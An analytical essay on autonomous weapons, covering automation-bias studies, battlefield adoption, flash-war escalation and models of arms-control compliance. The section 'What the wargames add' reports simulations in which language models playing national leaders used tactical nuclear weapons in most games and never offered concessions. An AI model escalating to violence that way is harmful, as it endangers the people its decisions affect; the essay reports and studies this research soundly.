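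Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested who over-trusts AI and who under-trusts it. Their study, published in a journal in 2024, covered 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After some practice, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an adviser described as either an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answers. The advice was right or wrong at random.

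About 20 per cent of people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched after hearing from the AI, compared with 25 per cent of those with a moderate background and 16 per cent of those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the machine, while complete beginners are warier. However, switching was the right choice whenever the AI had corrected a mistake, so these figures show how easily each group was persuaded but not how often switching was an error.

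A follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), distinguished correct advice from incorrect advice. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 people of similar age and education who had done the same task in the first experiment. The main results cover rounds in which participants could check the aircraft's features themselves.

| Result | West Point cadets | Similar members of the public |
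|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, share of all AI rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, counting only rounds with wrong advice (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, share of all AI rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were about half as likely as the public to follow the AI into a mistake. Military training may explain this, but so may timing, because the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets took it in 2025, after most people had seen chatbots make errors. The cadets also switched answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested rather than still in testing. Like the officer who wanted 95 per cent accuracy, they responded to evidence of reliability.

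Kahn and colleagues call the result in the last row algorithm aversion, but the figure is probably much too high as a measure of distrust in AI. They counted everyone who didn't switch, and the number of rounds suggests that this includes people whose first answer already agreed with the AI. They also acknowledge that the measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

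None of the participants had anything at stake, and none had worked with the same machine for months. That matters because an earlier review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more errors of this kind when a machine is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. So the people supervising a very reliable weapon could be the most careless. People can also lose confidence quickly, as the American military did when it barred Patriot crews from using fully automatic modes after the 2003 shootdowns.

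Orders can produce the same carelessness. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that Israeli officers in Gaza had only seconds to check each AI-suggested target were probably wrong, which contradicts the Israeli officer who described spending 20 seconds on each one. They think the system's use reflected how much uncertainty commanders had decided to accept. If they are right, training individual officers to be more sceptical wouldn't have changed much, because the fault lay in the rules.

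### Whether distrust fades in war

People who expect a battlefield singularity assume that commanders will give up control once combat gets fast enough. Recent wars offer a partial test.

Commanders have embraced AI that helps people choose targets. American forces relied heavily on Maven in Iran. Kahn and colleagues report that, even before that war, an American corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell that had required more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Ukrainian pilots adopted terminal guidance on a large scale. But a person chose the target in nearly all of these attacks, so this evidence shows that commanders trust a good system when a person makes that choice.

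Adoption of full autonomy has been much slower. Ukraine reportedly tested it in combat in 2024, but more than four years into the full-scale war, its rules still forbid it at the final stage of an attack. Russia went further with the V2U drones that carried no modem. The two armies adopted different policies under the same pressure, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that war inevitably reduces distrust of autonomy.

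Adoption is also an imperfect measure of trust. An army may avoid full autonomy because its politicians forbid it or because its software can't yet identify targets reliably. A soldier may launch a drone they distrust because nothing else is available.

Being under fire may even increase the demand for a human. The Modern War Institute article describes a 2017 study in which American soldiers who direct air strikes trusted crewed aircraft more than drones when troops on the ground were under attack. Drone operators disputed the findings. Human pilots were flying those drones remotely, so the soldiers seem to have wanted a pilot who was physically there. They would presumably have trusted a drone with no human in control even less.

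Experience can raise or lower trust. Lushenko cites research showing that people often start with high trust in AI and lose it when the system makes mistakes. Decades of use have made automatic missile defence routine at sea, but the weapon's task there is narrow and the crew can see whether it works. A commander who sends drones without radios 50 kilometres behind enemy lines may never learn what they hit, so even drones that perform well might not earn much trust.

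### Chinese doubts and Chinese purchases

Bresnick (2024) found many doubts about military AI in Chinese journals, although some American strategists worry that Chinese commanders will have fewer doubts than American ones. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on 59 that discussed obstacles. Twenty of the 59 came from people affiliated with the PLA (China's armed forces), and most of the rest came from defence companies and universities.

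The writers worried that nobody could explain or fully control what AI systems do, and that an enemy could trick the systems. They also pointed out that an autonomous weapon can't be tested in every situation it might meet in war. Some problems were specific to China, which hasn't fought a war for over four decades and so has little combat data for training AI. Experts from a naval academy complained that some military data existed only on paper. Bresnick reports the concern that soldiers who don't trust such systems will use them badly or not at all.

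Most of the writers still wanted China to develop military AI. Bresnick also warns that many of them had no access to secret programmes, that censorship may have shaped what they wrote, and that their influence on the PLA is unknown.

The PLA's procurement requests give a rather different impression. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China’s Military AI Wish List*, examined thousands of the PLA's public requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. *China’s AI Arsenal* (2026), a Foreign Affairs article based on CSET's procurement research, reports that the PLA is developing drone swarms that can identify and track an enemy and coordinate attacks. Many of the requests set short deadlines, which allow quick and fairly cheap experiments.

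So the PLA is buying despite doubts about trust. But a request for a prototype shows only what an army wants to try, not whether a colonel would release the finished weapon in battle, and cheap experiments are a sensible way to buy something you aren't sure about. The requests are also more recent than the journal articles, so some of the writers may have changed their minds.

The Foreign Affairs article adds that China's leaders don't trust the PLA's chain of command and may be tempted to use AI advice in place of inexperienced officers. Kania pointed out in 2017 that such distrust could push them either towards autonomous weapons or away from them. If it pushed them towards such weapons, a field commander's doubts might have little effect on whether the weapons were used, and China would lose less of the advantage to disuse.

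### When the supplier refuses

Software companies can also keep AI out of a weapon. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced awards of $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to Klare's *AI Goes to War* (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused two days later. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the court opinion that these details come from.

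Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI could undermine democratic values in these two cases. He also argued that the most advanced models weren't yet reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, an objection that would weaken as models improved. Pentagon officials replied that unmanned weapons would always be under human oversight and that private companies couldn't restrict how the military used AI. Their reply was mainly about who should decide, and it didn't address reliability. Human oversight is also a weaker promise than having a person approve each target.

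In March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days. Anthropic challenged two legal designations in separate courts. *Anthropic Beat the Pentagon in Court* (Isenberg, 2026) reports that on 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of them unlawful, calling it retaliation against protected speech. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The Pentagon could therefore continue to exclude Claude, although *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (Press Rundown, 2026) said the company was considering further review.

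The dispute probably has little effect on the military value of full autonomy. The Pentagon had three other large suppliers, and the drones that recognise targets in Ukraine often use small, free vision models that no company can withdraw. A company's refusal would do more harm if a force had already built a weapon around its model. If replacing the model kept the weapon out of use for 180 days, a 30 per cent gain would average about 15 per cent over that year.

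### Which occasions commanders choose

The simple discount assumes that the weapon helps equally on every suitable occasion. Suppose instead that it adds 60 per cent on a third of those occasions, such as long flights under heavy jamming, and 15 per cent on the rest. The average is still 30 per cent, but the result now depends on which occasions commanders are willing to use it for.

| When commanders use the weapon | Overall gain |
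|---|---|
| On every suitable occasion | 30% |
| On the third where it helps most | 20% |
| On a third chosen at random | 10% |
| On a third where it helps less | 5% |

If Ramos is right about where autonomy works, commanders may well allow it where it is most useful, such as in defending a ship at sea. The discount would then be smaller than how often they use it suggests. But if they mainly trust it on easy missions, where a person could have chosen the target almost as well, they will gain very little.

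Armies could use exercises to measure whether commanders will rely on an autonomous weapon. For each mission that suited the weapon, they would record whether the commander released it, the reason if the commander did not, and the result. A few hundred such records would be much more useful than another survey of attitudes, although commanders may take risks in an exercise that they would avoid in a war.

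All these figures also assume that a commander who rejects full autonomy can switch the same drone to human choice. Suppose the human-choice system destroys 100 targets a week and full autonomy 130. A force that uses full autonomy a third of the time and human choice the rest destroys 110. But if the force has bought only drones without radios, like the later V2Us, nobody can choose targets for them in flight, and it destroys about 43. That is less than half of the 100 it would have destroyed with the human-choice system alone.

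## Pricing the risk of unintended escalation

If opposing commanders both release autonomous weapons, the machines could react to each other and start or widen a war before anybody has decided to. Strategists call this a flash war. None has happened, so the argument relies heavily on a comparison with the flash crash in the American stock market on 6 May 2010.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

That afternoon, with prices already falling, an investment firm set a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, whose value follows an index of 500 large American companies. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The rule looks sensible because a busy market usually has plenty of buyers.

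High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. About ten minutes later their programs began selling them, according to The Economist's *What caused the flash crash?* (2010). These sales raised the trading volume, so the firm's program sold faster. The high-frequency programs then passed contracts rapidly among themselves, which added a lot of volume but hardly any lasting purchases. If such trading doubled the volume from 100,000 contracts a minute to 200,000, the firm's program would sell 18,000 a minute instead of 9,000, even though no new buyers had appeared.

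FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that between 2.32 and 2.45 p.m., investors who wanted to get out sold a net 80,000 or so E-mini contracts, while those who wanted to get in bought only about 50,000. The E-mini fell more than 5 per cent in under five minutes. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies was down almost 1,000 points on the day, or about 9 per cent, and a few shares briefly sold for one cent.

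At 2:45:28, a safeguard at the Chicago exchange halted E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders but couldn't complete a trade, according to IFM (2011), a financial education body. Buyers came back and the price began to recover. The firm's program kept selling until 2:51, while the price rose, which suggests that the loop between the programs did more damage than the original order.

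The pause didn't cover individual shares, and some of their prices kept swinging wildly for several more minutes. Exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. In June, regulators approved a five-minute halt for any stock whose price moves 10 per cent within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

### From trades to shots

A flash war would need a similar loop, with shots in place of sales. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, mention a simpler loop from bookselling. In April 2011 the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon reached $23.7 million because two sellers' pricing programs were reacting to each other. One program set its price just below the other's, and the other set its price about 27 per cent above the first. Each round raised both prices by about 27 per cent, and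 roughly 50 rounds would take a $100 book to that level. The rise took weeks, which shows that a runaway loop needs reactions that grow each time and nobody watching, but not great speed.

In a military loop, an exchange of fire grows only if each shot provokes more than one shot in return, on average. If that average is 0.8, a single mistaken shot leads to about five shots in all and the exchange dies out. If it is 1.2, there have been about 32 shots after ten rounds of replies, and the number is still growing. Machines that answer every ten seconds would get through those ten rounds in under two minutes, while officers who take ten minutes over each reply would need an hour and forty minutes, so faster replies leave leaders less time to step in.

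Removing human approval shortens each round, and it may also raise *r*, because people sometimes decide not to shoot back. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, knew that the system was new and thought that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Ground radars detected nothing. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that Petrov later said he had put the odds of a real attack at about even. Petrov nevertheless reported a malfunction, and he was right. A machine programmed to report any detected launch as an attack would have passed the alarm on.

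Scharre's main worry is that nobody could stop the loop. He pointed out in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018) that regulators can halt trading when prices move too fast, but battlefields have no such safeguard. The exchange could impose its five-second pause on all traders at once, so none of them lost by stopping. A navy that paused its own drones for five seconds might lose them to an enemy that kept firing. Exchanges could also cancel bad trades afterwards, but a navy could not undo the sinking of a ship.

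A state can still build a limit into its own weapons. If each side's drones may fire back only once before a person has to approve more, the exchange stops after two automatic replies, whatever *r* is. But this gives up some of the speed that full autonomy was meant to provide, and a state that fears losing its drones in the third round will be reluctant to adopt this limit.

Scharre also thinks that people handle vague orders better than AI systems do. An officer told to defend the ship but not start a war can work out what to do when an unknown drone approaches, even if nobody has spelled out what the order means in that case. Scharre doubts that AI systems would understand the consequences as an officer would, though he admits they might.

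### The pressure to strike first

Altmann and Sauer see the danger in a political crisis, when swarms of drones from both sides are close together but war has not begun. The software has a split second to respond to signs of an attack, and a swarm that waits may not survive. The software could mistake sunlight glinting on metal for a rocket flame, or an enemy's sudden turn for the start of an attack. Neither side can test for this beforehand, because neither will share its software with the other. During the Cold War, nuclear missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive, which left time to double-check false alarms.

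Both men belong to a group that campaigns for arms control on robotic weapons, and their article argues for a ban, but they are fairly careful about the limits of the argument. They say these mechanisms wouldn't operate against an enemy without autonomous weapons, and they don't estimate how likely escalation would be.

They also expect autonomous weapons to encourage deliberate attacks, because swarms are cheap, hard to defend against, and put none of the attacker's soldiers at risk. Michael Horowitz examined a related pressure in *When Speed Kills* (2019). He studied two features, faster operations and less human control, according to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*. He told a seminar, reported in NTI's *Risky Business*, that fighting at machine speed can help a country win sooner but can also make the country lose sooner. A government that expects to lose quickly has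 more reason to strike first.

Suppose a government scores peace at 100, a war it starts at 60, and a war the enemy starts at 10. Waiting is the better choice unless the government thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above about 44 per cent. Now suppose faster weapons make striking first more valuable, so that a war it starts scores 70 and a war the enemy starts scores 0. The threshold drops to 30 per cent. The enemy can make the same calculation, and each side's preparations make the other more afraid of an attack.

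Strategists who exaggerate the advantage of full autonomy may make a war more likely even if the weapons perform worse than expected, because leaders act on the advantage they believe exists. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) notes that before the First World War, leaders believed that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker. They turned out to favour the defender, but by then the war had started.

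The pressure could also affect how countries manage their nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) explains that a country might fear losing a conventional war too quickly to make a reasoned decision about its nuclear weapons. It might then plan to launch them on the first warning of an attack, or authorise local commanders in advance to fire them. Horowitz expects this mainly from states that doubt their nuclear forces could survive a first strike.

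### What the wargames add

Wong, Yurchak and colleagues ran a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a study from RAND, an American research organisation. The players commanded crewed and uncrewed forces and could choose how much autonomy to give their systems. The speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. Players also changed the autonomy settings to show resolve, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw away the steering wheel. Removing the chance to back down makes a threat more believable, but also more dangerous.

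The wargame is decent evidence that players can escalate in this way without intending to, but the study is explicitly exploratory, and a single game can't show how often such escalation would happen. To measure what machine speed added, the organisers would have to run the same crisis many times, with and without human approval. They would also have to justify how the simulated weapons responded, since a rule that makes them shoot back automatically could produce the escalation by itself.

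Researchers have since simulated crises thousands of times with language models in place of people. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive. Newer results look more alarming at first sight.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of nuclear-armed states in 21 games. Depending on the model, they used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 to 86 per cent of their games. They never chose any of the eight kinds of concession available, which ranged from a small gesture to complete surrender. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in open-ended games but far more aggressive in those with a deadline, where it used tactical nuclear weapons every time. Payne cautions that the deadline games also had different storylines,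 so the deadlines may not explain the whole change.

Payne also built accidents into the game. It occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and the opponent couldn't tell that this was a mistake. This resembles the false alarm that Altmann and Sauer fear. Accidents caused two of the three cases in which a model reached all-out nuclear war, though in both the model had already chosen something extreme, such as a final nuclear warning.

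Other experiments suggest that the results depend heavily on the set-up. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) let two AI-played states set their own goals in a border dispute, and the states found ways to avoid war. They did so again when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The conflict went nuclear only when that side had instructions to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version just a few times, and their players could invent moves instead of picking from a menu, so they don't claim to know why their results differed from Payne's.

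Instructions can reduce escalation as well. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, asked a small model to think about de-escalation before each move. Its average escalation score fell by 57 per cent, and its nuclear attacks stopped. Making its answers less random cut the score by 48 per cent. They tested only one model, but the changes needed few resources and no technical skill.

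The largest test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), put 151 scenarios to eight models in many variations and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, mostly threats. When the researchers asked the same question five times, with the options in a different order, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. Seven of the eight models were most likely to choose a nuclear option when advising North Korea.

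That inconsistency is probably the most useful finding for a military buyer, because an adviser that changes its answer when asked again is hard to test. But the experiments concern software that advises leaders or replaces them, not weapons that choose targets, and a state could have a hawkish AI adviser while people still approved every target. Most of the risk they reveal therefore shouldn't be counted as risk added by full autonomy, unless a language model commanded the swarm and decided when to return fire. The models also answered in text with no shooting in progress, so the experiments provide little evidence about the effects of machine speed. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, and may behave differently.

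### Time to stop

The best reply to the flash-war argument is that weapons have to travel. As the time budgets for ordinary strikes showed, flying often takes far longer than deciding. A drone that flies 50 kilometres at 100 kilometres an hour needs half an hour, during which a leader can telephone the other side. Even if the software replies instantly, an exchange at that range would last hours. (This assumes that the drones have radios, so that leaders can recall them.)

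RAND researchers list accidents by AI systems among six ways that AI could cause a major war, but conclude that none is likely to, partly because leaders usually manage crises instead of escalating them. In early July 1988, for example, the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner, and about two weeks later Iran accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq. The mistake didn't set off a wider war, although the United States and Iran had days to consider their response.

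AI Frontiers makes a similar point about the 2026 war with Iran. American drones found and destroyed hidden Iranian launchers in cycles so short that one analyst described a "90-second war", yet the attacks continued for months. Fast individual attacks evidently don't have to produce a fast, uncontrolled war. But people approved most of the American targets and the war had already begun, so it wasn't a test of how two autonomous forces would interact in a crisis.

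Faster machines may even calm a crisis. Horowitz argues that if software recognises a missile launch sooner, leaders get back some of the time that faster missiles take away. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) adds that better warning would make a country less likely to miss a real attack, which makes a surprise attack less promising. Both benefits come mostly from automating detection, which doesn't require full autonomy. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) think that machine speed could cause unintended escalation but that well-chosen automation could give leaders more time.

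Automatic missile defence is a partial exception, because its advantage does come from removing human approval. It also carries less risk than most autonomous weapons, because destroying an incoming missile kills nobody on the other side and so gives the enemy little new reason to shoot. The risk rises if the software also fires automatically at the launch point or mistakes a passing aircraft for a missile.

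These replies work badly when opposing forces are close together but not yet at war. Rival ships and drones in a narrow strait may be able to hit each other within seconds, and the first shot would start a war. The replies work just as badly for cyber operations, at any distance. Robert Work, who generally wanted people to keep control of lethal decisions, made an exception in 2016 for cyber and electronic warfare because they move faster than people can react. The harm could also be unusually large if conventional drones threatened missile submarines, warning sensors or the radios that carry nuclear orders, because the other side might think a nuclear attack was coming.

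On the front line in Ukraine, one more mistaken drone attack hardly changes a war in which both sides already launch thousands of drones. So the risk of escalation is probably small on long flights under jamming, where full autonomy helps most against moving targets. It is much larger in a tense strait in peacetime, where the advantage comes from shooting a few seconds earlier.

### Who bears the cost

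The expected harm from unintended escalation is the added probability of war multiplied by the harm the war would do, and nobody knows that probability. Armed forces have had automated weapons for over 40 years without a flash war, but the yearly risk could still be substantial. Even if it were a constant 7 per cent, 40 quiet years in a row would happen about one time in 20. Rival automated weapons have also rarely faced each other, so the past may understate the danger.

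An unintended war would harm the state that automates, as well as its enemy, its neighbours and anyone who trades with them. Suppose full autonomy is worth $10 billion a year to a state, and an unintended war would cost that state $5 trillion and everybody else $15 trillion. The table shows the yearly result, in billions of dollars, for different levels of added risk. All the figures are invented.

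| Added risk of war per year | Expected cost to the state | Expected cost to others | State's net gain | Net gain for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 1 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 15 | 5 | −10 |
| 0.3% | 15 | 45 | −5 | −50 |

Only the first cost column reduces the state's own gain, so only those costs restrain a selfish government. In the middle row, such a government would still automate, although the world would be worse off. The last column is too favourable, because much of one state's military gain is a loss for its rival.

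The added risk also depends on what the rival does. If Altmann and Sauer are right that the loop needs autonomous weapons on both sides, the first state to automate might add only 0.02 per cent and keep a gain of $9 billion. If the rival then copies the weapon, which it could do fairly quickly, and the added risk rises to 0.3 per cent, the first state loses its $10 billion advantage and is left with an expected loss of $15 billion a year. A government that calculates its gain as if its rival will still have people approving targets will leave out most of that cost.

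## Judging whether a promise of human control would hold

Once a state has estimated the benefits and drawbacks of full autonomy, it knows roughly what it would give up by promising that humans will decide on attacks, and roughly what it could gain by secretly breaking that promise. The gain from cheating is smaller than the full military advantage, because secrecy limits how the state can use the weapons. A navy can't hold large exercises with weapons it denies having, and a weapon nobody knows about can't deter an attack. But the harm an unintended war would do to other countries doesn't reduce the temptation to cheat unless those countries can penalize the cheater for it.

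### The condition for compliance

Suppose that each year a state can either keep its promise or break it. Breaking it brings a gain *g* that year, and there is a chance *q* that other states find out. If they do, they respond, perhaps by removing human approval from their own weapons or by cutting trade, and the cheat is worse off by *L* in every later year. Governments usually care less about next year than this one, so the state multiplies a loss next year by a weight *d*, a loss the year after by *d*², and so on. The total loss after detection is

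dL + d²L + d³L + … = dL / (1 − d)

The state suffers this loss only with probability *q*, so keeping the promise is at least as good as breaking it if

g ≤ d × q × L / (1 − d)

With *d* = 0.9 and *L* = 10, the total loss is 90. If the chance of detection is 5 per cent, the limit is 4.5, and a gain of 1 isn't worth the risk. At 1 per cent the limit is 0.9, and the same state will cheat. The threshold is a detection chance of about 1.1 per cent a year, so even poor monitoring can deter cheating if the punishment is heavy and lasting.

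The condition is the same for a state that plans to cheat for many years. Until somebody notices, the state faces the same choice every year, with the same gain and the same risk, so if cheating for one year isn't worth it, cheating for ten isn't either.

However, the formula assumes that punishment is certain and permanent, that the government is patient, and that monitors never accuse an honest state. The table relaxes these assumptions one at a time, with the chance of detection at 5 per cent.

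| Change to the example | Limit on *g* |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5 |
| Punishment lasts only five years | 1.8 |
| Punishment lasts only one year | 0.45 |
| Next year counts half as much as this year (*d* = 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Monitors wrongly accuse an honest state 3% of the time | 1.4 |

The fourth row describes a government that might lose a war next year and so cares little about what happens afterwards. In the last row, a state that expects punishment even if it is honest has less to lose by cheating.

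The formula also assumes that the state knows the real values. If its officials wrongly believe that nobody will notice, it will cheat. Someone must also be willing to impose the loss, and other countries may not be if they depend on the cheating state for gas or protection.

### The fear of being cheated

A state that would rather keep its promise may still break it because it expects its rival to cheat. Suppose cheating is worth 1 if the rival is honest but 4 if the rival is cheating too, since the state then avoids facing autonomous weapons with none of its own. If the state puts the chance that the rival is cheating at *p*, its expected gain from cheating is

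(1 − p) × 1 + p × 4 = 1 + 3p

If *d* and *L* stay the same and the chance of detection is 1.5 per cent, the limit is 1.35. A state that fully trusts its rival keeps the promise, but one that puts *p* above about 12 per cent breaks it. The rival can reason the same way, so both may cheat even though both would prefer that neither did.

If the chance of detection is 5 per cent, the limit of 4.5 is high enough that the state would stay honest even if it were sure its rival was cheating. This result is probably too optimistic, because once the rival's cheating was discovered, the agreement would probably collapse and the state would have less punishment left to fear.

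Exaggerated claims about full autonomy make this fear worse. If a government believes that cheating would bring its rival a gain of 5, above the limit of 4.5, it will assume the rival is cheating even if the true gain is only 1.

Fear can also lead states to leave an agreement openly. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines in the winter of 2025–26, citing the threat from Russia, which had never joined it. The treaty let them withdraw with six months' notice, so they could leave without violating it. A treaty on human control with a similar clause might lose members in the same way.

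### Why inspections are hard to agree

Inspections ought to remove much of this fear, but states seldom accept them. To explain why, Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model one state that may arm in secret and another that watches and can respond with war or an arms race. The condition for a deal resembles the inequality above. The benefits of the deal, multiplied by the chance that cheating is detected, must be at least as large as the expected benefit of arming minus its cost.

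In this model, arming takes time, but a state may finish before anyone notices, so the faster it can arm, the more closely others must watch it. Coe and Vaynman therefore expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar impact, because warships are large and easy to tell from civilian ships. Full autonomy is more like a cyber weapon, because a drone looks the same from outside whether or not its software waits for a person's approval.

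Their most surprising result is that a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation, if inspections revealed only whether a state was arming. Enough inspectors could make detection almost certain, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race. But inspectors also see other things, so a deal needs enough openness to catch cheating but not so much that the other side learns how to win a war and decides to start one.

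Iraq is their clearest example of how a state can keep to the limits and still fail to convince its enemies. It had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors, who wanted to enter the palaces where Saddam Hussein lived and question the security office that had hidden the programmes but also protected him. The CIA had reportedly used earlier inspections to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Senior American officials took Iraq's refusals as evidence that it had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

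States have reached agreements when they could check on each other without inspectors. The naval treaties between the world wars limited battleships, which took years to build and usually stood in the open, where spies could see them. Talks in 1964 on freezing nuclear arsenals failed, but the SALT I talks succeeded after satellites had improved enough for each superpower to monitor the other.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles needed inspectors because the missiles were small and mobile. The United States first demanded access "anytime, anywhere", then realised it couldn't accept the same on its own territory. It then proposed access to a single missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing how other missiles worked. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals resisted inspections more to hide incompetence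 than to protect military power. According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), a later book by Vaynman, political changes such as a new leader can also make agreement possible.

For autonomous weapons, the conflict between openness and security looks severe. Inspectors would want to see the software that recognises targets and determines when to fire, but an enemy that obtained this software could find ways to fool it. The inspection might not prove much either, because engineers could install different software an hour after the inspectors left. So even a large number of inspectors probably could not always catch cheating.

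A closer equivalent of the missile sensor might be a sealed recorder at each control station. It would store when a person approved each target and when the weapon struck, but no pictures or code. If a state skipped approval in 2 per cent of its attacks and inspectors checked 100 records at random, they would have an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. But the state could forge records or leave some attacks out. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral monitor could look at secret material and report only whether a state had complied, though both sides would have to trust it.

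War provides some evidence without anyone's consent, such as the wreckage of Russian V2U drones that had no modem. A drone with a working radio is harder to judge, because its wreckage may not show whether anyone used the radio.

A state could also keep a person in the loop but reduce how much that person checks. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, says that the American military reportedly aims to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. At that rate, 84 officers working at once could spend five minutes on each decision, while nine would have about 30 seconds. Both arrangements put a human in the loop, so a promise of human control that didn't specify how much time or information the human needs would permit either.

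### Switching when war begins

A possible reply to all this is that cheating in peacetime gains very little. An honest state could keep human approval until a war started and then remove it with a software update. Its rival would gain only a head start, lasting until the honest state had switched. So the yearly temptation would be

Chance of war that year × months of head start × gain per month of fighting

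Suppose full autonomy is worth 10 for each month of fighting, the chance of war is 3 per cent a year, and an honest state needs two months to switch to full autonomy. Secretly removing human control is then worth 0.6 a year. With *d* = 0.9 and *L* = 10, a 0.7 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the honest state could never switch and the war lasted a year, secret removal would be worth 3.6 a year, and deterring it would require a 4 per cent chance of detection. If the honest state could switch in a day, secret removal would be worth almost nothing.

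This is a good argument against counting the whole wartime gain as a reason to cheat in peacetime. But a two-month head start may matter far more than the example suggests. If a successful surprise attack in those months is worth 200 instead of 20, the temptation rises to 6. A crisis also raises the temptation. If the chance of war in the coming year goes from 3 to 40 per cent, a head start worth 20 becomes a temptation of 8, well above the limit of 4.5 that applies when the chance of detection is 5 per cent.

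Switching to full autonomy may also take longer than installing an update, because the recogniser must be trained on the enemy's vehicles and commanders need to see tests before they trust it. A treaty that banned the use of full autonomy but let states develop and test it would keep a cheater's head start short. Banning development too would lengthen that head start and make cheating more tempting.

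The arms talks between the world wars are a less encouraging precedent. The great powers considered limiting air forces, but civilian factories could quickly start making military aircraft, and officials worried that in a war states would convert airliners into bombers. According to Coe and Vaynman, this made cheating tempting and hard to detect, and no agreement followed. The comparison is inexact because a country with a large aircraft industry could convert more planes than its rivals, while two countries with similar drones could switch them to full autonomy about equally fast. If one side could switch much faster, the other would have reason to cheat early.

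The easier it is for everyone to abandon human control when war starts, the more likely the promise is to hold in peacetime, but the less it means in war. A promise that held only until the first shots could still be valuable, because an unintended war seems most likely to begin when rival ships and drones are close together in peacetime. It would do little for civilians once the war was under way.

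### Missions and exemptions

A state doesn't have to make the same promise for every kind of attack. The table gives invented yearly temptations for a state that expects a war soon, and the chance of detection needed to outweigh each one if *d* = 0.9 and *L* = 10.

| Mission | What removing the person adds | Temptation | Detection needed | Would a promise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | Extra shots in the last seconds | 6 | 6.7% | Probably not |
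| Deep strike under jamming | Attacks on moving targets after the link fails | 3 | 3.3% | Doubtful |
| Ground combat near civilians | A little speed, minus many errors | 0.5 | 0.6% | Fairly likely |
| Nuclear command | A launch even if leaders are dead | Below 0 | None | Yes, for most states |

The order of the missions is better supported than the numbers. In the third row, a government that doesn't mind killing civilians has more temptation to break the promise, so the people who most need the promise may be facing the government least likely to keep it.

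Full autonomy in nuclear command is a net disadvantage for a state that could retaliate after an attack anyway, because one false alarm could destroy it. A state that doubts its missiles would survive a first strike may see an advantage. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two rivals probably agreed on this mission first because neither was giving up much.

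Exempting the missions where states would be most tempted to break a promise could make it more likely to hold for the rest. If one promise covered the first three rows, a state could gain 9.5 by breaking it everywhere, and others would need a 10.6 per cent chance of detection to deter it. If the promise exempted missile defence, the gain would drop to 3.5, and a 5 per cent chance would be enough. The interwar naval treaties were also narrow, excluding aircraft and armies, but they restrained the building of large warships for over a decade.

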